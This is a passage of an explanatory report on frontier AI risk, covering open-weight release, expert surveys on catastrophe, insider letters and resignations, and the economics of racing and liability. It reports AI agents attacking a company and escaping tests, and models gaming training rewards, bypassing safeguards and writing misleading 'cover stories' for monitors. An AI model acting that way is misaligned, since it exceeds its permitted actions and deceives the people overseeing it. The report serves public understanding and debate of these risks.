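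The advantage can still outlast any single model. If every new ability reaches selected defenders six months before it becomes freely available, those defenders always have newer tools than attackers who rely on open models. In biology, a head start of a few months probably helps less, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus.

Restricted access also excludes honest people. Independent researchers who are paid for the software flaws they find could not use Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They shifted some of their effort to other companies rather than leaving the market. Huawei and Lenovo also had no access to the model, although people in many countries depend on their products.

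### When the argument becomes an excuse

Suppose five companies could each publish a dangerous model next month. Each reasons that the other four will publish anyway, so holding back would achieve nothing. All five publish, and each claims to have added no risk, although attackers would have had no such model if all five had waited. Safety policies make this outcome more likely if they let a company relax its rules when its rivals relax theirs.

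The argument is sound when people can already download a model that matches the new one at the dangerous task. The refusal Constantinides and Quick met is a good example, since several free models answered the same question. A high general score is not enough to show that a downloadable model matches the new one at that task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models, though it was then the strongest open-weight model they had tested on offensive cyber tasks.

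A forecast that rivals will catch up is a much weaker justification for releasing a model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SC Media. That was a good reason to give defenders access quickly, but would have been a poor reason to give it to everyone on the same day. Releasing a model can also help rivals catch up sooner, because they can study it and train their own models on its answers.

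Developers of open models also don't always publish as soon as they can. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, citing the model's hacking ability (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Two weeks gives defenders very little time, but the delay shows that safety concerns can affect when a competitor releases a model, which proponents of the marginal-risk argument tend to treat as impossible.

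### The case for publishing the weights

Supporters of open-weight release also think it has benefits. Anyone can examine the model, including researchers independent of the developer, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer. It can also keep using the same version for years, because the developer cannot change or withdraw it.

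Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Defenders often need a model to analyse malicious code, and a classifier could easily mistake their request for an attacker's. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

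The political argument for publishing weights is about who controls the use of AI. With Glasswing, one private company chose which organisations could protect their software with the best available tool. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026 Anthropic abruptly disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an American export-control order, which the government later lifted. Anyone who had built a business on those models lost access. Neither a company nor a government can switch off an open model that someone has already downloaded. Publishing weights therefore spreads control over how people use AI, though only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model.

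The same permanence is the main argument against publishing a model with dangerous abilities, because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot withdraw one it has already published. That favours publishing models some months behind the frontier, after defenders have used the closed ones to look for flaws. The delay would leave biologists and small security companies waiting for tools that larger organisations already had.

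## How serious researchers and employees think the risks are

People who have followed the same incidents and trials still judge the overall danger very differently. They disagree about how much the models increase someone's ability to do harm, whether society can adapt in time, whether people can control more capable systems, and how soon such systems will exist. A person can be relaxed about one of these questions and alarmed about another, so dividing people into optimists and pessimists hides much of what they disagree about.

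### How much the models add, and whether society keeps up

According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that led to modern AI, sees a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans, potentially within a decade. He expects AI to design computer and biological viruses, and to be able to cause chaos just by talking to people.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the biological part. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the work,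 since scientists already ask models which experiments to run. Xing's point is consistent with the laboratory trial, in which few novices finished, while Larsen's reply assumes a system that nobody has built yet. But Xing's objection doesn't apply to hacking, which has no laboratory step.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best case that the risks are real but ordinary. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that a new ability changes little until organisations build products around it and people reorganise their work, which took decades with earlier inventions. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill. Slow adoption leaves time to write rules and build defences outside the model. For example, an email filter can stop a phishing message whether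 a person or a machine wrote it.

The attacks on default passwords support this view, because ordinary maintenance would have stopped many of them. But criminals can adopt a new tool without waiting for a hospital to reorganise, and the slowness that delays the hospital's use of AI also delays its security updates. The intrusion into Hugging Face is even harder to fit into the argument, because most of the trouble there came from a model that no customer had ever used.

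### Whether people can control more capable systems

The people most worried about losing control of AI point to how developers train models. Training rewards a model for results, so a model that cheats successfully gets the reward too. People can still catch much of this cheating, but they may not catch a system that is better than they are at deception. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, told TVW that building it with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong".

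Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic concede much of this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anthropic would benefit if they could truthfully say the opposite.

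People could also lose control of AI without it escaping. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, worries about how many decisions people hand to AI, including whom to kill in war. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he argues that society gives AI more power as it automates more of the economy.

Dario Amodei and many AI lab employees accept that the danger is serious but think careful developers can manage it, given enough time. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that more powerful models follow their users' intentions better most of the time. Anthropic's simulations give this some support, since its newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. But the newer models still took such actions fairly often, and a lapse by a more capable model can do more damage.

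Yann LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover misunderstand intelligence. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that humans want to dominate because evolution favoured it, and that machines, which did not evolve, need not have that drive. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a clever machine to crave power, but it is less convincing after the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked a company to find out how a test worked, which required no desire for power.

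Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has a low opinion of language models but still fears the harm they could do. He has argued for years that they are unreliable and lack real understanding, and in November 2026 he suggested that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". But in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and he argued that year that even mediocre AI can do serious harm if enough people use it or depend on it.

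Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Nobody can usefully test the claim that AI will kill everyone, but researchers can test some of the steps toward that outcome, such as whether a model will deceive its monitors or break out of a test. Those who predict disaster would be more convincing if they said which results would change their minds.

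### How soon

Jacob Coxon wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

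Short timelines usually rest on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, finds that today's models make this plausible but researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about what would follow. The process might speed up dramatically or hit an obstacle, such as a shortage of chips or worthwhile experiments.

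AI researchers' forecasts about timing vary widely with the survey year and the wording of the question. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked them when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. But when researchers in the latest survey were asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Some of that 56-year gap may be reasonable, because the two questions define the milestone differently, but it is much too large to treat 2042 as a precise forecast.

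People's views of the companies depend heavily on how soon they expect superintelligence. A researcher who thinks the control problem is unsolved but superintelligence is 50 years away can regard today's developers as fairly harmless. Coxon also thinks the problem is unsolved, but believes there may be only a few years left to solve it.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading outlets in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

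In answer to one question, respondents estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the most optimistic quarter gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That seems slightly overstated, since half of the respondents gave at least 10%.

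These figures cover both extinction and futures in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose their power over events. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Nolan reports that in the 2022 survey the typical answer was 5% when the question asked about AI in general, but 10% when it specified losing control of advanced AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

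Because the response rate was low, the researchers who replied may not be representative. For the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to answer. This kind of self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event, and the median answer before it began was around 50%.

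The latest survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which now publish less in these outlets. Respondents also answered it before the intrusions of 2026. The survey is therefore evidence of how worried published researchers already were before the current alarm, but very weak evidence of what people inside OpenAI or Anthropic think now.

Other surveys asked about different outcomes and periods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The news site Cybernews polled researchers in October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled Nordic researchers, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

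| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 published AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power, with no end date in the main version | Median 10% |
| Delphi study, 2026 | 272 international experts | More than a million deaths or over $100 billion of losses within five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
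| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | A catastrophe caused by AI this century | Over four in ten gave at least 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet, 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | From very low to 60–80%, and some refused to estimate |

The Delphi result sounds the most alarming, but it uses the mildest definition of catastrophe. Losses of $100 billion would be less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. The 24 risks also include unemployment and environmental harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept many of these answers without changing their view. The experts thought practical countermeasures would help but still put five of the risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, above 10%.

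Asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of the Cybernews respondents chose malicious use, and 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power. Both answers were more common than systems pursuing their own goals. With only 103 respondents, random error alone could shift these percentages by nearly ten points.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and LeCun, led more than 100 experts in weighing published research for the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. They did not vote on a probability of catastrophe. The report found that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities for full loss of control. That is less alarming than the position of Bengio himself, who has backed calls to pause AI development. A report that many experts and governments have to accept will naturally make more cautious claims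 than its most worried contributor would, which makes its warnings about misuse harder to dismiss.

### Letters and resignations

In 2023, leaders of AI companies were willing to warn publicly that their technology might cause human extinction, as long as the warning did not call on them to stop building it. The first of two well-known statements that year called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so. The second said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no restrictions, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic both signed it.

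Criticism from employees became more specific in 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June, the open letter "A Right to Warn" asked companies to protect staff who raise concerns and to stop using agreements that forbid criticism. Six of its 13 signatories were anonymous.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has much broader support, including from management. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Nolan later counted more than 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Leike, now an Anthropic employee, also signed.

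The signatories warn of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. But the commentator Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they ask for ways to coordinate a slowdown later, not for a slowdown now. That modest request made the letter easier to sign. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI can keep creating better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI is as transformative as electricity, society should be deliberate about introducing it. The letter is strong evidence that concern about speed extends well beyond a few dissidents, but it doesn't show how many signatories expect a catastrophe.

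Coxon was blunter when he resigned two months later. He was 27 and had spent three years working on the main training of models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

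### The Axios report

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said recent advances had made some models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

The sources gave two technical reasons. As models improve, they get better at gaming the rewards used to train them, including by bypassing safeguards. They also reveal less of how they reach an answer. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something forbidden, but the most advanced models have reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, this common safety check is becoming less useful as developers'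 need for it grows.

Insiders disagree about what to do. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Several employees said executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and people who knew what release would involve feared that the companies would put profit first.

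OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that, to improve security, it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model. Neither company denied the central claim in its reply. But IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* points out that the report doesn't name the employees or include any answer from executives to the charge about profits.

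Two dozen sources are enough to show that a serious debate is under way, but not to establish how many employees "many" refers to. The claim about containment is easier to believe because OpenAI has already described agents escaping a test. The claim about cover stories needs more evidence. Outsiders could check it if the companies let them compare the models' reasoning with what the models did.

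### How much weight insiders deserve

Employees have used unreleased models, and they know things outsiders can't, such as whether a safety team found a problem and what happened next. Marks said that more senior employees are more concerned. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers tone down in public the fears they express in private. Outsiders can't verify what people say in private, but Hubinger and Marks publicly backed much of what Coxon said while they were still working at Anthropic.

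But the people who speak up may not be typical. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of the leading laboratories and has published 12. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade itself calls the sample unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and safety teams are over-represented. People may join a safety team because they are already worried, and employees who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to give an interview about it.

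Money can bias testimony in either direction. An employee with shares may gain if investors believe the company's models are almost frighteningly powerful, or lose if a warning brings regulation. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade series to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had unusually little financial stake, which makes it hard to call his warning a sales pitch, though his forecast could still be wrong.

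Anonymity protects people who might lose their jobs, but it also prevents readers from judging what a source could have seen. Two dozen anonymous people who heard about the same test from the same colleague would provide little more evidence than that colleague alone.

Insiders deserve the most trust when they describe what they have seen. Hubinger, for example, is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence. Insiders' predictions about what a superintelligent system would do deserve less trust, because nobody has any experience of one. Expertise can even mislead people, as it misled the virologists who tried to predict the laboratory trial's result. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by an outside body with a published response rate, would show whether the people now speaking are exceptions.

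### What a probability of catastrophe can mean

People in the industry call their estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity "p(doom)". Hubinger puts his above 10% for the next decade. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss.

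These numbers express the strength of a person's belief, since there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. She is right that an expert's number is not a measurement. But a lack of data is no reason to put the chance at zero, and by saying "over 10%", Hubinger at least tells listeners that he means something much more likely than a meteor strike.

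The figure can't be interpreted without a period and a definite outcome. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, but a 10% chance over a century is only about 0.1%. Reports often state the period inaccurately. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, but the L.A. Times summarised it as "this decade", and Shendruk gave the date as 2030. It also matters whether the estimate assumes that governments will act, because a low number might mean that someone thinks the danger is small or that they expect others to prevent it.

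There is no good way to score these estimates. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 unrelated events, anyone can check whether about 20 of them happen. Human extinction can happen only once, and no one would survive to check the estimates. The best available check is whether the same people accurately predict nearer events, such as when a model will first pass a particular test.

### Agreeing on the danger without agreeing on the remedy

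People with nearly the same estimate of the risk act on it very differently. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, and says he would otherwise leave. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight, while Hubinger still works at the company. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport found Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon more shocking than the resignation itself. Amodei wants companies and countries to slow down together, but Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation and could simply stop.

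Researchers in the Cybernews poll were similarly split. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and about a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. These answers depend on more than how dangerous the researchers think AI is. Someone may oppose a halt because they expect AI to cure diseases, or because they think another country would ignore the halt. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

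The remedies can also conflict. Researchers who mainly fear misuse may want companies to keep dangerous models away from the public. LeCun, who most fears central control of AI, thinks this would make matters worse. He and these researchers could both sign a statement that AI poses serious risks and still disagree about a law restricting open-weight models.

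## Why a company may take risks that the public would refuse

A company might want to release a model that the public would want withheld, even if everyone agreed on how dangerous it was, because the company would collect the profit while other people shared the danger. The following example uses invented figures to show how.

Suppose a company has finished a model, and delaying its release to improve the safeguards would cost $3 billion in lost business. Releasing it now adds a 0.5% chance of a disaster that does $1,000 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion, which is more than the cost of waiting. But the company owns only $100 billion, so courts could not make it pay more than that, and victims would win only half the time. The company therefore expects to lose 0.5% × ½ × $100 billion, or $0.25 billion. That is a twelfth of the cost of waiting, so a company that cares only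 about profit would release the model now.

The other $4.75 billion of expected harm is an externality. If the company had to bear that too, it would wait. The public would also prefer it to wait, unless customers badly need the model. If the delay cost customers more than $2 billion, an early release would do more good than harm overall, though the people who benefited might not be the ones put at risk.

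Stricter courts alone would not make the company wait. If victims always won, it would still expect to pay only $0.5 billion. If it had unlimited money but won half its cases, it would expect to pay $2.5 billion. It would release the model in both cases, because it would wait only if it expected to pay for more than 60% of the harm.

If a rival will release a similar model regardless, a company that waits alone prevents only $1 billion of the expected harm. Even a company that counted everyone's losses as its own would then release its model, because waiting would cost it $3 billion. If both companies waited, they would prevent the full $5 billion of expected harm at a combined cost of $4 billion. The combined cost is less than $6 billion, twice the cost of waiting alone, because neither company would lose customers to the other.

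So a company that cares about harm to others may need an agreement with its competitors before it can act on that concern. An agreement alone isn't enough, because two companies that cared only about profit would have no reason to spend $4 billion protecting other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI competition, divides the incentive to race into impatience for profit, the hazard to others, and the contest between developers. Liability law mainly addresses the hazard to others.

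### What a court could collect

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to compensate its victims in full. Such a company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily could. Trout thought that many start-ups could not, and was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

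Anthropic has since become much richer. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that in June 2026 the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. It could therefore pay $20 billion, but that is a fiftieth of the harm in the hypothetical disaster.

The shareholders would also lose if a disaster destroyed the company. People familiar with the share sale expected it to value Anthropic at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. A 0.5% chance of losing $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $7.5 billion, which would justify accepting a delay that cost $3 billion. Trout similarly argues that the usual theory of judgment-proof companies ignores the future profits they could lose. By this reasoning, the most valuable developers should be more careful than small ones with little to lose.

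But the shareholders might not lose everything. If investigators had only a 50% chance of tracing the disaster to the company, and the company then lost half its value, the expected loss would fall to about $1.9 billion and the company would release the model after all. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can prove which model contributed to an attack. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of people losing trust in what they read online, where it may be difficult to hold any one company liable. It adds that future generations cannot penalise a company at all.

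A company may also expect the government to pay for some of the damage. After a catastrophe, it would probably pay for rescue work and relief, and it might support a developer it considered vital to national security. But nobody knows how the government would respond, and Trout observes that a disaster could instead provoke harsh regulation, which would give companies a reason to be careful.

### When a rival is close behind

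The worked example treated the rival's decision as fixed, but in a real race each company's choice affects the other's. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team values at zero.

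In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it. Its value to the other teams depends on the enmity between them, *e*. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues derive other formulas for teams that know more. The table shows the results of their formulas when *µ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum.

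| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra rivals can reduce the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. Reducing enmity also lowers the danger. If *e* is 0.5, the 60% in the table falls to 20%.

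Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can make a team less cautious. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind takes just enough risk to stay in front. At maximum enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how they compare with their rivals are more cautious, because reducing safety might gain them nothing.

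These percentages don't estimate any real danger, because the model assumes that one team wins everything and that each team chooses its safety level only once. Frontier developers sell competing products for years and can respond to each other. As in the model, though, competition among them can produce recklessness even when all of them would suffer in the disaster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high, even if no government tells them to. When the risk is in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

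The model supports the idea that fear of disaster can restrain selfish companies. But the companies in it count only their own lost profits, so they could keep racing at a risk far higher than the public would accept.

Secrecy does harm in this model, whereas ignorance made the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* safer. The results differ because the two firms in this model can react to each other. A firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an informal truce more tempting. Real developers can also react to one another, so this result is more useful for them.

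Companies may also keep racing because they don't trust each other to stop. In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from those remarks and examine why such a pause is hard to arrange. In their model, each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate, a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

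Models show only what follows from their assumptions, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behaved. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but also a growing risk to the person who chose it, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Appetite for risk did not fully explain participants' choices, which also depended on their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. The experiment is evidence about competition but not about willingness to harm strangers, because the risk fell on the participants themselves. Volunteers in a game are also a poor substitute for a company's board.

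Several well-meaning companies can be more dangerous than one. Suppose five developers each want only to benefit humanity, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Trout thinks it applies to AI companies run by idealistic founders.

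### The bills Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus lets outsiders see how much pressure the company is under. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge that arose when the company became more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million, despite a small operating profit in the second quarter.

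Trout described start-ups that could collapse if they stopped growing, which put pressure on their managers to neglect unlikely disasters. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic no longer fits that description, because it doesn't have to release its next model to avoid bankruptcy. Its strongest financial reason to hurry is now the size of its future bills.

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in Anthropic agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade. Some of these are conditional, so the final cost could be lower. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report of about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Under these agreements, Anthropic owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft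 $31 billion "regardless of actual usage".

Spread evenly, the $450 billion would come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate, which would just about cover the computing but leave little for anything else. So the contracts Anthropic has signed make sense only if it keeps growing.

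Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month under one contract once all the promised capacity is available, probably in December 2026. One month's payment is about equal to the cost of the whole delay in the worked example. Anthropic would still owe the money if it postponed a model, though it could use the chips to run older models or do safety research.

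Customers mostly pay Anthropic by usage, so its income can fall quickly if they switch to a rival's models. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. thezvi attributes slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with competitors, including GPT-6 Astra. Sales still rose 45% in three months. A company can evidently survive a few months without the best model, but a few years would be much harder for one that has promised to buy this much computing.

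According to the prospectus, people within Anthropic are also concerned about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who are warned of these risks can protect themselves by paying less for the shares or not buying them, but people who might suffer in a catastrophe have no similar choice.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission, which gives them some freedom to put safety first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares less because of this. The duty makes it easier for the board to defend a costly delay, but it does not specify how much profit the board should give up. The founders will also keep just over half of the votes on ordinary matters.

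### Companies with more and less to fall back on

OpenAI seems to be under greater financial strain than Anthropic. Mint reports that OpenAI's losses deepened in the quarter when Anthropic made its small operating profit. According to older estimates that Trout collected, OpenAI was already losing money in 2024, when it had revenue of $3.7 billion, lost about $5 billion, and spent over $5 billion on research and development. A company that depends on investors has to keep persuading them that it will grow, and a delayed model makes that harder.

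Google and Meta make large profits from other products, mainly advertising, so either could postpone a model for a year without endangering the company. A court could also seize more assets from them than from OpenAI. If companies took risks mainly because they were short of money, Google and Meta should be noticeably more careful than OpenAI.

AI companies with other sources of income may not be more cautious. A profitable business also gives a company something to defend, and Trout cites a 2022 report that ChatGPT was a "code red" for Google's search business. Google gains from Anthropic's growth too, because it owns some of Anthropic's shares and sells it computing power. METR documented incidents of misbehaving agents from all the major AI companies, including those with other income.

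### Shares, silence and the law

Employees at these companies often receive part of their pay in shares, some of which they lose if they leave too soon. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000 if a delay reduced the price by 5%. A catastrophe would endanger them too, but a single employee's effect on that risk may seem tiny, while the financial loss is easy to see. Coxon resisted this pressure when he left Anthropic before his shares vested, but we can't infer from one case how many others do.

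Many Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity. This reduces their personal interest in a high share price but doesn't remove it, because their charities will receive more if the company does well. Someone who expects the money to save lives may even find it easier to justify a risk.

OpenAI once discouraged criticism by asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After this became public in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised for the clause and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. The company then released most former employees from the promise. The threat could have worked without OpenAI carrying it out, because people who kept quiet would have given it no reason to.

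Most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, so they offer limited protection to employees who think their company is doing something lawful but dangerous. California's SB 53 now also protects employees who have good reason to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Companies may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide a way to report such concerns anonymously.

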